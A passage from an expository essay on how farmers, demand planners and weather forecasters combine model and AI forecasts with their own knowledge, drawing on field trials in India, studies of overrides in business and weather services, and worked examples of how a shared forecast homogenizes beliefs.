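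The farmers had reasons to be cautious. They had never used this forecast, and most of its track record came from running the model on past years, which can make a forecast look more accurate than it will be in use. The message also predicted a dry spell from 20 June and continuous rain only after 29 June, so some farmers may have taken the later date as the real start of the rains.

Farmers also changed what they planted. In this region an early monsoon means a longer and better season, so farmers who expect one invest more. The forecast was for an average year, and Burlig and colleagues divided farmers into three equal groups by what they had expected beforehand. The table compares farmers in the forecast villages with farmers elsewhere who had similar expectations.

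| | Had expected early rains | Had expected average rains | Had expected late rains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall investment, in standard deviations | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.31 |
| Land cultivated | −22% | −3% | +21% |
| Spending on seed, labour and other inputs | −9% | −4% | +31% |
| Share growing a cash crop, in percentage points | +2 | +5 | +17 |

Farmers who had expected late rains clearly invested more. Those who had expected early rains cultivated less land, but the fall in their overall investment could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups is much too large to be due to chance, so farmers were responding to how the forecast differed from what they already believed, rather than treating it as an instruction to plant more or less.

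The effect on profits is hard to judge, because floods in July damaged the crops of about half the farmers. Food consumption per person was 7% higher in the forecast villages.

### Knowledge and noise in farmers' expectations

Differences between villages accounted for 54% of the variation in what farmers expected before the forecast. The other 46% was within villages, between neighbours who would get their first monsoon rain at nearly the same time. Some of these differences between neighbours may have come from private information, and others from habit, a bad memory or carelessness with the beans. A forecast that draws everyone towards one date may destroy useful knowledge if the differences mostly reflect private information, but it helps farmers if they are mostly noise.

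Burlig and colleagues report some evidence that may help separate the two, though that was not their aim. Farmers with more land tended to expect earlier rains, and it is hard to see how owning land would help them predict the weather. Household heads who still lived in the village where they were born tended to expect later rains. Living in one place for a long time could bring real knowledge, but their later dates were no more accurate in 2022, when the rains came close to the date the average farmer expected.

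There is also some evidence that farmers' expectations reflect knowledge. *Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025) cites earlier work by Xavier Giné and colleagues in semi-arid India, which found that farmers less able to cope with risk had accurate expectations of the weather. These farmers lose most from a mistake, so they have the best reason to look for signs and remember how well they worked. If that is why their expectations were accurate, at least part of the disagreement in a village reflects how hard different people have tried to learn to predict the weather.

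The bean task could provide a better test. A farmer who moves her beans from where the past ten years put them believes she knows something about this season. If farmers tended to move their beans in the right direction over several seasons, they must have known something. The farmers who received no forecast also did the task twice, so researchers could check how consistent their answers were. Consistent answers alone would not show that the farmers knew something, though, because they could also come from habit.

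One season cannot settle the question, and 2022 was especially unhelpful because the rains arrived at about the usual time. In such a year, a farmer who always gives the usual date looks as well informed as one who has read the signs correctly. Alur and colleagues' test, which swaps the predictions for similar cases, would not work either, because the monsoon began in the same two-week period for everyone in the Telangana study. Swapping two neighbours' predictions would therefore leave the total error unchanged.

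### Which signs of rain deserve weight

*Can AI models help farmers in the face of uncertainty?* (Scoones, 2026) describes farmers who check official forecasts against their own experience, the direction of the wind and the behaviour of animals. Such signs can easily be known only to the farmer, since no satellite records how the animals on one farm behave, but that doesn't guarantee they are useful.

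The official start of the monsoon, its arrival in Kerala near India's southern tip, is a sign that Indian farmers follow closely but that has almost no value for most of them. Farmers usually wait for it and then rely on past knowledge, word of mouth and government bulletins to judge when the monsoon will reach them, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative (2025), a group at the University of Chicago. Burlig and colleagues cite research showing that the date in Kerala has almost no correlation with the date in other parts of the country. In Bayes's rule, an early start in Kerala therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should hardly change when a farmer in Telangana expects the monsoon.

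This sign can mislead, as it did in 2025. According to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, the monsoon reached the south early that year, and most people expected it to be early elsewhere too. But it advanced for about a week and then stopped for nearly three weeks.

In 2026 the India Meteorological Department predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, five days ahead of the usual date (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, 2026). The rains arrived about five days later than the forecast's four-day margin of error allowed, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026). But even a perfect forecast for Kerala would have given most Indian farmers little help in deciding when to sow.

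Researchers can test a sign like the wind in the same way, by comparing it with the weather that follows. Suppose a farmer notes the evening wind on 100 days, and rain follows on 30 of them. If the wind changed before 18 of the 30 wet days (60%) and 14 of the 70 dry ones (20%), the sign is three times as common before rain as before dry weather, which makes it useful to someone with no forecast.

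To find out what the sign adds to a forecast, she has to compare days with the same forecast. Suppose the forecast gave a 60% chance of rain on 20 days, and 12 of them were wet. If the wind changed before eight of the wet days and four of the dry ones, the sign is only 1.3 times as common before wet days as before dry days, so it overlaps heavily with the forecast. Twenty days are too few to be sure, but she could collect more within a few seasons. The monsoon begins only once a year, so collecting 100 observations of a sign for its arrival would take a century.

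By then the sign might no longer work. Surendra and colleagues describe how the rains in Karnataka's coffee districts have become more variable, with more extreme downpours and more frequent droughts, which makes the monsoon harder for farmers to predict on their own. A sign that worked for a farmer's parents may therefore deserve less weight today. She has few chances to notice that it has become less reliable, and each failure could also be bad luck.

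Some of the most useful local observations are much simpler. In late June, a farmer knows whether the rains have started in her village, which a forecast based only on average dates would ignore. The AI forecast that India sent to farmers in 2025 took into account whether the rains had started, so this knowledge was no longer only local.

### How false alarms change trust

Even a farmer who knows exactly how reliable her own signs of rain are has to decide how much to trust the forecast. Surendra and colleagues studied how this trust changes with experience, first in games and then with a real forecast service in Karnataka.

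In July and August 2023, 1,212 coffee farmers played two games with imaginary forecasts. In one, they advised a trader of goods such as hot tea, which sells better in the rain. They saw the chance of rain in two villages, chose where the trader should go and bet one to five points on that choice. A computer then chose the weather at random using the stated odds, so it rained in about 80% of cases where the forecast was 80%.

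Farmers picked the better village about 87% of the time. After a round in which the forecast weather did not occur, they picked it about three percentage points less often and staked about a quarter of a point less. The odds in the game were correct by design, so a miss was no evidence about the quality of the next forecast, and unless the farmers doubted the odds, they were reacting to bad luck.

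The real service reached over 27,000 coffee farmers in 2024. Every five days, it called them with a recorded forecast of rainfall for the next five days. Farmers answered about 61% of calls when the last forecast had been right. After a false alarm, when the service had predicted rain and none fell, that share was 9.2 percentage points lower, a drop of 15%. When Surendra and colleagues compared each farmer only with the same farmer at other times, the drop was 4.5 points, or about 7%. The smaller figure is probably the better measure of how one person reacts, because it excludes lasting differences between farmers.

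False alarms did less damage when the service had started well. If the first five forecasts were all correct, the effect of a later false alarm was 36% smaller. Surendra and colleagues explain this with a model in which a farmer's belief about the chance of rain is

final belief = (1 − *T*) × own belief + *T* × forecast

where *T* is her trust in the forecast, from 0 to 1. After each forecast she updates her trust:

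new *T* = (1 − *g*) × old *T* + *g* × *a*

Here *a* is 1 if the forecast was correct and 0 if not. The weight *g* on the latest result shrinks as she gains experience. In one of their simulations, *g* is 0.2 for the first forecast, 0.1 for the second and 0.04 for the fifth.

Suppose two farmers each start with a trust of 0.5 in a forecast service and see four correct forecasts out of five. The first farmer sees the miss first and ends with a trust of 0.54, while the second sees it last and ends with 0.65. Now both farmers' own observations suggest a 30% chance of rain, and the service forecasts 80%. The first farmer will settle on 57% and the second on 63%. Their answers differ only because they saw the miss at different times.

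In the model, trust can also change the influence of local knowledge without any change in its value. When *T* falls after a false alarm, the farmer's own belief automatically gets more weight, although it is no more accurate than before. Her belief gets less weight if the forecast happens to be right early on and *T* rises, even on a day when she has seen something important. This resembles naive advice weighting, except that the weight changes with the forecast's record. A researcher who saw a farmer ignore a forecast might think she was using local knowledge when she was only reacting to last week's false alarm.

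Some loss of trust after a miss is reasonable. A farmer who has just joined a service doesn't know how accurate it is, and she learns a little from each result. The forecasts covered squares about 18 kilometres across, so repeated false alarms could also mean that her valley is drier than the land around it. But even a calibrated forecast will sometimes miss, so she should lose trust only if misses come more often than the stated odds imply.

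Farmers without working irrigation, those who grew the more weather-sensitive Arabica coffee and those who disliked risk reacted more strongly to false alarms. These farmers can lose more from a wrong forecast. If Giné and colleagues' finding applies to them, their own expectations may also be more accurate, so returning to their own judgement would do them less harm.

A farmer who doesn't answer a forecast call may distrust the service, but may also be busy or have already heard the forecast from a neighbour. In a phone survey of about 500 users, those whose last forecast had been a false alarm were 14.5 percentage points less likely to say they had recently relied on the service for a decision, but they were not detectably less likely to say they trusted its forecasts.

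Some farmers also received recorded calls explaining that forecasts are sometimes wrong and recommending using them together with "other trustworthy local information, and your own experience". Farmers who got these calls reacted less strongly to forecast errors, but they answered about 3% fewer forecast calls overall, probably because they were tired of so many calls. Surendra and colleagues measured whether farmers kept answering the phone, but not whether they followed the advice to use their own experience.

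### An AI forecast for 38 million farmers

In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the start of the monsoon to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The texts arrived two to four weeks before the rains, according to *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, a registry entry by Precision Development, a non-profit that helped run the programme. The forecast correctly predicted the long pause that followed the monsoon's early start in the south, so a farmer who gave it more weight than the news of early rain in Kerala would have been right that season.

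The programme's organisers quote Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh who prepared earlier and switched to more profitable crops after reading the forecast. He had mostly relied on experience and local knowledge before, and told them, "I will rely on the information shared by scientists in the future." Tiwari is one satisfied user chosen by the organisers, but his words suggest that he may replace his own judgement with the forecast instead of combining the two. Nobody measured how good his judgement was, so it is unclear whether he would lose anything by doing this.

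There is still little evidence on how other farmers responded. Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025) reports that in phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions, mainly how they prepared the land and when they sowed. Farmers change their plans every year for many reasons, and the surveys had no comparison group, so they cannot show how many of the changes the forecast caused. Government call centres conducted the interviews, so some farmers may also have given the answer they thought the government wanted.

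A randomised trial in the state of Odisha should provide better evidence. Farmers in 57 administrative blocks received the forecast by both text and recorded call, while those in about 60 other blocks received only the text. Researchers then interviewed 1,007 farmers from the first group and 1,051 from the second. Because both groups got the forecast, the trial measures the effect of adding a call, not of having a forecast. If the two groups planted alike, the texts might have been enough, or the farmers might have ignored both the texts and the calls.

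*Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025) lists planting dates and crop choice among its main outcomes, and the date farmers expected the monsoon among its secondary ones. The first interviews took place in August, after the rains had come. Farmers asked in August what they had expected in May might shift their answers toward the date the rains came. The researchers planned a second round of interviews on yields, sales and spending, and the AEA RCT Registry (2026) shows that they moved the trial's end date to June 2026. Precision Development had posted no results by July.

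Farmers may respond weakly to a forecast because they overlooked it, rather than because they preferred their own knowledge. The Innovation Commission's evidence review, *Weather Forecasts* (2025), discusses an earlier study in which forecasts changed little. The farmers received up to 100 messages a month, including market prices and crop advice, and may hardly have noticed the forecasts. The Odisha researchers also asked whether farmers remembered the forecast, which helps distinguish between the two explanations.

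The programmes are growing. In May 2026, the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI monsoon model (Mukherjee, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, 2026). In September, the OpenAI Foundation announced $60 million to help governments bring weather and crop disease forecasts to 100 million farmers in South and Southeast Asia and East Africa within three years (*AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, 2026).

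The foundation bases its case on three sets of randomised trials, including the one in Telangana. In another, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested a phone advice service with 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha (*The impact of digital agricultural extension service*). That trial is separate from the one on AI monsoon forecasts, and the Telangana forecast did not use AI. The Odisha and Telangana trials support the view that farmers act on useful information, but neither shows how farmers combine an AI forecast with what they know.

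### Judgement when the odds are unknown

Scoones wrote his article partly in response to the foundation's announcement. He accepts that forecasts have improved and that trials in India appear to show benefits. But he objects that forecasts leave farmers with uncertainty, by which he means situations where nobody knows the probabilities. He argues that forecasters who treat these situations as risks with known odds give people false confidence. He adds that the data used by AI models have large gaps in much of Africa, so the models may produce recommendations that are wrong for local soils and climates.

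He therefore wants governments to help farmers and agricultural advisers compare and discuss several sources instead of relying on one. This matters in Zimbabwe, where the agriculture ministry wants to train its 14,000 staff to use AI.

The point about data fits the rule for combining evidence. Where weather stations are scarce, forecasts usually have larger errors, so a farmer's own observations deserve more weight. Her signs are also less likely to repeat information the model has already used. An adviser in a district with few stations therefore has good reason to ask farmers what they have seen. Lee reported that AI models do worse on record-breaking weather, which gives some support to Scoones's warning about unfamiliar conditions.

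But a forecast can be useful without removing uncertainty. With a calibrated probability, a farmer knows how unsure she should be and can decide whether to take the risk. Unprecedented weather can make those odds wrong, but local signs also come from past experience and may fail in the same season. Scoones makes a good case that judgement remains necessary, but he offers no evidence that farmers' judgement improves on a good forecast, or that farmers who discuss several sources predict better. In a discussion, people could learn what only one of them had noticed, but they could also count the same forecast several times, once from the radio and again from each neighbour who had heard it.

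### Whether farmers keep what they know

A trial can show that a forecast improves farmers' beliefs on average even if some farmers stop using valuable knowledge of their own. Suppose eight out of ten farmers know only the usual date of the rains and are typically off by 12 days, while the other two have a good local sign and are typically off by only four. All ten then switch to a forecast that is typically off by six days. Their average error falls from 10.4 days to six, which would rightly count as a large gain in any trial, but the two farmers with the sign now do worse. If the sign's errors were independent of the forecast's, those two could have combined them and been off by only 3.3 days. The other eight could have done the same if the two had shared their sign.

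The same problem affects a common way of judging forecasts, which is to check whether they change farmers' decisions. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) argue that such a change shows that a forecast helps farmers, provided they understand it correctly. This avoids judging from a single harvest, which depends heavily on luck. But a farmer who abandons good evidence for a worse forecast also changes her decision. The researchers recognise that people who take a forecast at face value benefit only if it is better than what they already knew. They consider it infeasible to include every farmer's private information in the forecast, so some of that information will be lost unless farmers keep using it themselves.

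Surendra and colleagues came close to collecting the data needed to check this in their study of the Karnataka service. They asked 334 farmers how much rain they expected over the next five days. Among those who did not receive the service, 37% named the right category of rainfall, compared with about 51% of those who did, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The farmers without the service expected the same category as its forecast 46% of the time, perhaps because they had heard other forecasts or drawn the same conclusion from the weather. If they were often right in the 54% of cases where they disagreed with the forecast, they had private information worth keeping, but the study does not report how often they were right.

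Researchers could then check whether farmers who receive the forecast still use the same information. Suppose farmers without the forecast are often right to expect less rain than it predicts when the wind comes from the east. If farmers with the forecast repeat it on those days instead of lowering their estimates, they have lost what they knew, even if their beliefs are more accurate on average.

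Such a test has to include seasons in which the forecast is wrong. The Telangana forecast was off by more than a week in 13 of the 50 years in its record, and a good local sign would have helped most in those years. The trial took place in a year when the forecast was right, so farmers who gave up their own signs had little reason to regret it.

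## When professional forecasters and managers should override a model

Many managers and weather forecasters have the authority to override a model, and their employers often keep both the model's forecast and the final one. The standard example of a justified override comes from Paul Meehl, even though he generally favoured formulas over experts. If a formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore it.

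### Why people see too many broken legs

A formula that predicts cinema visits has no input for broken legs, because they are too rare to estimate their effect from past data. But even without such data, anyone can tell that a man with his leg in plaster will probably stay at home.

Most unusual facts are much weaker evidence than this. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, so a fact should reverse the prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on nights when the professor stays in as on nights when he goes out. If a cold is twice as common on nights when he stays in, it lowers the odds to 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance that he will go out.

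Suppose that over a year a colleague overrides the formula on one night when the professor has a broken leg and on ten nights when he has a cold. The broken-leg override gains her one correct prediction. On the other ten nights she is right about twice, while the formula would have been right about eight times, so she ends the year with about five fewer correct predictions than if she had never overridden it.

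Almost every case has something unusual about it, so a person who looks for exceptions will keep finding them. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) review experiments in which people adjusted statistical forecasts without any extra information, partly because they saw patterns in random variation. In one experiment, people kept adjusting even though a display showed that their changes were making the forecasts worse and costing them money.

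### What happened when companies adjusted their forecasts

The largest early study of overrides in business, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), used more than 60,000 demand forecasts and outcomes from four companies. Software produced a forecast for each product, and planners could then change it. Their adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Planners also did worse when they raised a forecast than when they lowered one.

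The 2006 working paper on the same project gives more detail, though its figures may differ from the final ones. Three of the companies made medicines, food and household products, and they adjusted 61% to 92% of their monthly forecasts. The fourth, a retailer, adjusted about a tenth of its weekly forecasts. In the table, an adjustment counts as large if it was above the median for its direction and type of company.

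| | Model's median error | Median error after adjustment | Small adjustments in the right direction | Large adjustments in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 77% | 82% |

When the retailer's planners made a small upward adjustment, it was in the wrong direction more than half the time. The model had no overall tendency to underestimate sales of the products whose forecasts they raised, yet after their changes the median forecast was 39% above actual sales. The manufacturers' upward adjustments reduced the median error but increased the mean error from 29% to 40%, so a minority of them must have made the forecasts much less accurate.

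An adjustment reduces the error if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the correction needed. If the model forecasts 100 units and customers will buy 120, any increase of less than 40 helps, but an increase of 60 doubles the error. A planner who is sure of the direction but not of the size should therefore make a modest change. This is consistent with the finding that large adjustments did better, because planners probably made them when they had stronger evidence, and a trivial change can't improve a forecast much even when it is right.

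Optimism is one likely reason upward adjustments did worse. Planners agreed on the final forecasts in meetings that usually included sales and marketing staff, who may have been too hopeful about their own promotions. A company may also prefer a high forecast to avoid running out of stock. But ordering systems usually assume the forecast is unbiased, so an inflated forecast leads the company to hold too much stock.

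These results come from much simpler models than today's. The software mostly extrapolated past sales, so planners often knew about promotions it didn't account for. Repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than the retailer's system.

Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied a stronger system, using 30 million AI forecasts of daily sales at a large European retailer in 2019. Planners no longer improved accuracy on average, and they still raised forecasts too readily. Their large upward changes were common and often wrong, while their large downward changes were rarer and generally more accurate.

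### When overrides help

Forecast accuracy matters because it affects profit, which Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured directly in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. At a car parts retailer, merchants' overrides of a data-driven decision tool reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining ones. A part for a recent car model has a short sales history, so a merchant who knows how many of those cars are on the road may have information that the tool lacks. If a part has sold steadily for fifteen years, its past sales probably reflect most of what the merchant knows.

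*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts when there was little historical data or the environment was uncertain. They made forecasts worse when stakeholders pressured them or their incentives were poor. But *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023), a retail field experiment, found that people contributed most when uncertainty was low and the forecast horizon was long.

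These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because "uncertainty" can mean two things. If sales vary randomly, neither the model nor the manager can predict them, and the manager is likely to mistake noise for a pattern. Fildes and colleagues also found that adjustments helped less for products with erratic sales. But if sales are uncertain because a competitor has just closed, the model may have no data on such an event, while the manager may have a good idea of what customers will do next.

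Useful overrides tend to have a specific reason. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* gives the examples of a supplier's strike, a weather event and a competitor with supply problems, provided the system doesn't have information about them. A planner who can name such an event can also check whether the model already includes it, which she can't do if her only reason is that the forecast looks low.

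Even a manager with a good reason to override a model may struggle to work out how much to order. If a shop loses three times as much from a missed sale as from an unsold item, it should order enough to have a 75% chance of meeting all demand, which is usually more than it expects to sell. Flicker (2025), in *Managerial Insight and Optimal Algorithms*, proposes a method that uses past forecasts to turn a single estimate of demand into a probability for each possible level of demand, from which a computer can calculate the order. In eight experiments, this method did better than every alternative Flicker tested, even when participants received their private information as images, colours or tones. These were laboratory tasks, but they suggest that a manager can contribute what she knows without overriding the order herself.

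### Snellman's warning to weather forecasters

Weather services have compared people with models for longer than most businesses have. By the 1970s, US forecasters received automated guidance, which used statistical formulas to turn the output of physics-based models into local forecasts. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, Snellman (1977) warned that forecasters were starting to pass this guidance on unexamined, a practice he called "meteorological cancer". A forecaster could get through a shift by putting the computer's numbers into words, without using any knowledge of meteorology.

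Snellman blamed the incentives, since managers usually criticised forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who did so and were right. Snellman also doubted that people who accepted the guidance every day could perform well in a crisis, comparing them to athletes who never practise.

His evidence for a decline was thin, as he partly admitted. Forecasts for Chicago had become slightly worse over six years and then recovered, which could have had many causes. Starting in December 1975, he tried to reverse the decline he saw by having the National Weather Service's Western Region send its offices weekly rankings of how much they had improved on the guidance for the chance of rain. That winter the offices issued their best rain forecasts yet, and their lead over the guidance for the later forecast periods was larger than ever.

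The rankings may not explain all of the improvement, because forecasters' lead for the later periods also grew nationally that year (National Weather Service, 1981). The top office, San Francisco, had continuous access to films made from satellite images, to which Snellman attributed part of its success. Its forecasters could see approaching weather that the guidance had missed, so they had private information as well as motivation.

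### How much forecasters added to the models

Better guidance can quickly reduce how much forecasters add, as the national figures show. The table gives the percentage by which forecasters improved on the guidance, measured by average error for temperature and squared error for the chance of rain. Each year begins in April.

| | Temperature, first 12 hours | Temperature, third 12 hours | Rain, first 12 hours | Rain, third 12 hours |
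|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 17.7% | 6.4% | 11.6% | 0.9% |
| 1975 | 6.7% | 2.8% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| 1977 | 5.6% | 3.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% |

Forecasters usually improved on the guidance most in the first 12 hours, when the latest observations are most useful. Their lead on temperature fell sharply after the service introduced better statistical formulas in 1973. Both the guidance and the forecasters became more accurate between 1966 and 1977, but the guidance improved more. Its typical temperature error fell from 5.3 to 3.8 degrees Fahrenheit, while that of the forecasters fell from 4.1 to 3.6.

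Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, studied a national forecasting centre whose staff could consult many models. They scored heavy-rain forecasts by dividing the area where heavy rain was both forecast and observed by the area where it was forecast, observed or both. For first-day forecasts of an inch or more of rain, the forecasters scored 20–40% higher than the main American models and 5–15% higher than the European one.

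But the forecasters did not beat the best automated product, which blended several models and corrected their usual errors. In 2012, the two did not differ significantly in forecasting an inch of rain on the first or third day. For three inches, the forecasters beat the individual models on the first day but not on the third, and again did no better than the corrected blend. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, a corrected set of European forecasts was significantly better than the forecasters' own.

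Novak and colleagues also found that when forecasters changed a standard temperature forecast slightly, they reduced its error by about 5%. When they changed it by at least 8 degrees Fahrenheit, they usually went in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. This is some evidence that they recognised broken-leg cases. But the standard forecast wasn't the best available, so some of those large changes may have corrected errors that a better blend would have removed automatically.

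Weather services have since reduced routine editing. Just and Foley (2020), in *Streamlining the graphical forecast process*, report that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology found an automated first draft to be generally about as good as the official forecast. For days three to seven, forecasters there now start from the draft. They change it only where it has known weaknesses and the weather could seriously affect the public, and they record their reasons. Some forecasters fear that blended forecasts will smooth away extremes, or that they themselves are being "automated out of a job".

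### Forecasters and AI weather models since 2025

AI models have become the strongest guidance for some kinds of weather. The US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). When Hurricane Isaias approached in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, but DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle.

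The centre's forecasters have also done well. CIRA's *New Publication*, a summary of the centre's 2025 results, reports that official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks were better than the 2020–24 average at every lead time. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October, NOAA figures show that the official track forecast beat nearly all the models. The exception was DeepMind's, which was comparable or slightly better. DeepMind's model also gave the best intensity forecasts for most periods in 2025, with the official forecast second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

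In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) reports that DeepMind's model also had smaller average track errors than the official forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific in the 2026 season up to early September. The official forecasters could see the AI's prediction, so on average they would have had smaller errors if they had copied it. They still had good reason to be cautious about a model with only one full season behind it. Reducing track error is also just one part of their job, which includes avoiding confusing jumps from one forecast to the next and helping people decide what to do.

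Germany's weather service is having its forecasters test an AI model before relying on it. *AICON* (2026) reports that they have compared the model's forecasts with those of other systems in daily practice since September 2025. If they find that it repeatedly fails in a certain kind of weather, they will have a specific reason to override it there. Lee reported that AI models are weak at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, which could be another reason to override them. Even then, a forecaster might do better using a physics-based model than her own estimate.

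Better models have clearly reduced how much people improve routine forecasts of temperature, rain and hurricane tracks. The business evidence suggests the same, but the 2009 and 2022 studies covered different companies, so they can't show a trend by themselves. Much less is known about rare cases, which have little effect on average accuracy even when an override prevents a disaster.

### The selection problem

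Comparing the forecasts people changed with those they accepted is a misleading way to judge overrides, because people override models in unusual cases, which are often harder to predict. In the 2006 paper, the manufacturers' median error was 13.6% for forecasts they left alone, 17.6% for those they raised and 15.7% for those they lowered. But the model's own median error on the adjusted products had been over 20%, so by this measure the adjustments helped.

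Choosing cases by their outcome causes a different distortion. Snellman reported that forecasters predicted 28% of the occasions when low cloud restricted flying at an airport, while the guidance predicted 11%. But someone who predicted low cloud every day would score 100%. A fair comparison must also count false alarms, and the service's official scoring rated the two about equal. Snellman reasonably objected that this scoring gave too little credit for spotting dangerous conditions, but the share of events predicted doesn't show whose forecasts were better. The same issue affects comparisons between models, and *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) examines how the choice of evaluation method changes their rankings.

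A weather service can avoid the selection problem by saving both the automated forecast and the forecaster's version for every case and scoring them against what happened. Both can be scored against the same outcome because the override doesn't change the weather. The automated forecast should be the best one available when the forecaster had to decide. Otherwise she may get credit for correcting errors that software could have fixed, or for seeing later observations.

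In business, an override can change the outcome used to judge it. Suppose the model forecasts 100 sales and a planner lowers this to 60. The shop stocks 60, sells them all and turns away 40 customers. Its records show sales of 60, so the planner's forecast looks exactly right and the model's looks 40 too high. This could explain part of the apparent advantage of downward adjustments in the studies of demand, unless the researchers could correct for lost sales.

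A company could run a fairer test by asking managers to submit their overrides as usual, then applying a random half of them and using the model's decision for the rest. Because managers wanted to override the model in both groups, the difference in profit between the groups would measure the effect of the overrides. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments on a similar question at the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms set most prices and managers can override them.

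Testing whether overrides improve profits requires many cases. Suppose that overrides raise the profit on a product by 5% on average, while profits vary between products with a standard deviation of 50%. The company would need about 1,600 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. No company will see 3,200 cases in which a manager knows a rare, decisive fact that the model lacks, so it would have to group overrides by the reasons managers gave for them. Managers need to record these reasons before they know the outcome, because afterwards it is easy to remember a lucky guess as a well-reasoned one. The company should also check a sample of the forecasts that managers accepted, to find cases where they missed a fact that would have justified an override.

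## Whether a shared forecast makes people's beliefs alike

A shared forecast can create a risk for the group even if it makes each person more accurate. A manager who wrongly accepts a model's forecast for one product causes a limited loss, but if a hundred farmers follow the same wrong forecast, they all sow at the wrong time, and the district may run out of seed when they have to sow again.

People's beliefs homogenize when the differences between them shrink. This can happen because everyone has moved closer to the truth, or because everyone now repeats the same source's error. Suppose ten farmers expect the rains on dates scattered across June, and a week later all expect them around the 10th. Their agreement is good evidence for that date if each has seen better signs in her own field, but if all ten have read the same text message, it is little better evidence than the message alone.

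The spread of people's beliefs and the correlation between their errors help to tell these cases apart. The spread is the variance of beliefs about one event, which researchers can calculate before anyone knows the outcome. To calculate the correlation, they need the outcomes of many events. If the spread falls while errors stay uncorrelated, people have probably learned separately, but if the correlation also rises, they are probably relying more on the same source.

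### One forecast for a hundred people

Suppose that 100 farmers each estimate when the rains will begin, with independent errors that have a variance of 4, so each is typically off by two days. Most of these errors cancel when somebody averages the estimates, and the average has an error variance of only 4/100, or 0.04. All 100 then receive a forecast with an error variance of 1, independent of their own errors. By the rule for combining dates, each farmer should give the forecast a weight of 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, which leads to

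each farmer's error variance = 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8

error variance of the group average = 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4/100 = 0.64

Every farmer's estimate is much more accurate than before, but the group average is much less accurate. The forecast's error is the same in all 100 estimates, so averaging cannot remove it.

| | No forecast | Weight of 0.3 | Weight of 0.8 | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
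| Each farmer's error variance | 4 | 2.05 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Spread between farmers | 3.96 | 1.94 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Correlation of two farmers' errors | 0 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Error variance of the group average | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 1 |

In any group, the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the spread between them, so in each column the last row equals the first row minus the second. With a weight of 0.8, the forecast reduces each farmer's squared error by 3.2 but reduces the spread by 3.8, so the squared error of the average rises by 0.6.

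A weight of 0.3, which is typical of advice-taking experiments, is a mistake for each farmer because it leaves her with an error of 2.05 when she could have had 0.8. But it keeps the group average fairly accurate. The best column therefore depends on who uses the estimates. A farmer deciding when to sow her own field needs her own estimate to be accurate, while an irrigation official who asks 100 farmers when to release water from a reservoir only needs their average to be.

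The official can often undo the damage. If she knows the forecast and the weight *w* that farmers gave it, she can work back to what each one believed before:

initial estimate = (final estimate − *w* × forecast) / (1 − *w*)

For example, if the forecast is 10 days, *w* is 0.8 and a farmer's final estimate is 12 days, the initial estimate was (12 − 0.8 × 10) / 0.2, or 20 days. When the official does this for all 100 farmers, the average of the recovered estimates again has an error variance of 0.04. She doesn't need to know *w* exactly. If she assumes 0.8 but the farmers really used 0.75, the recovered average has an error variance of about 0.13, compared with 0.57 for the average of their final estimates.

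At a weight of 1, the formula divides by zero. Every farmer reports 10 days, so nobody can tell who had expected 20 and who had expected 5. There is also nothing to recover if the forecast has led farmers to stop making observations, as in the knowledge-collapse model.

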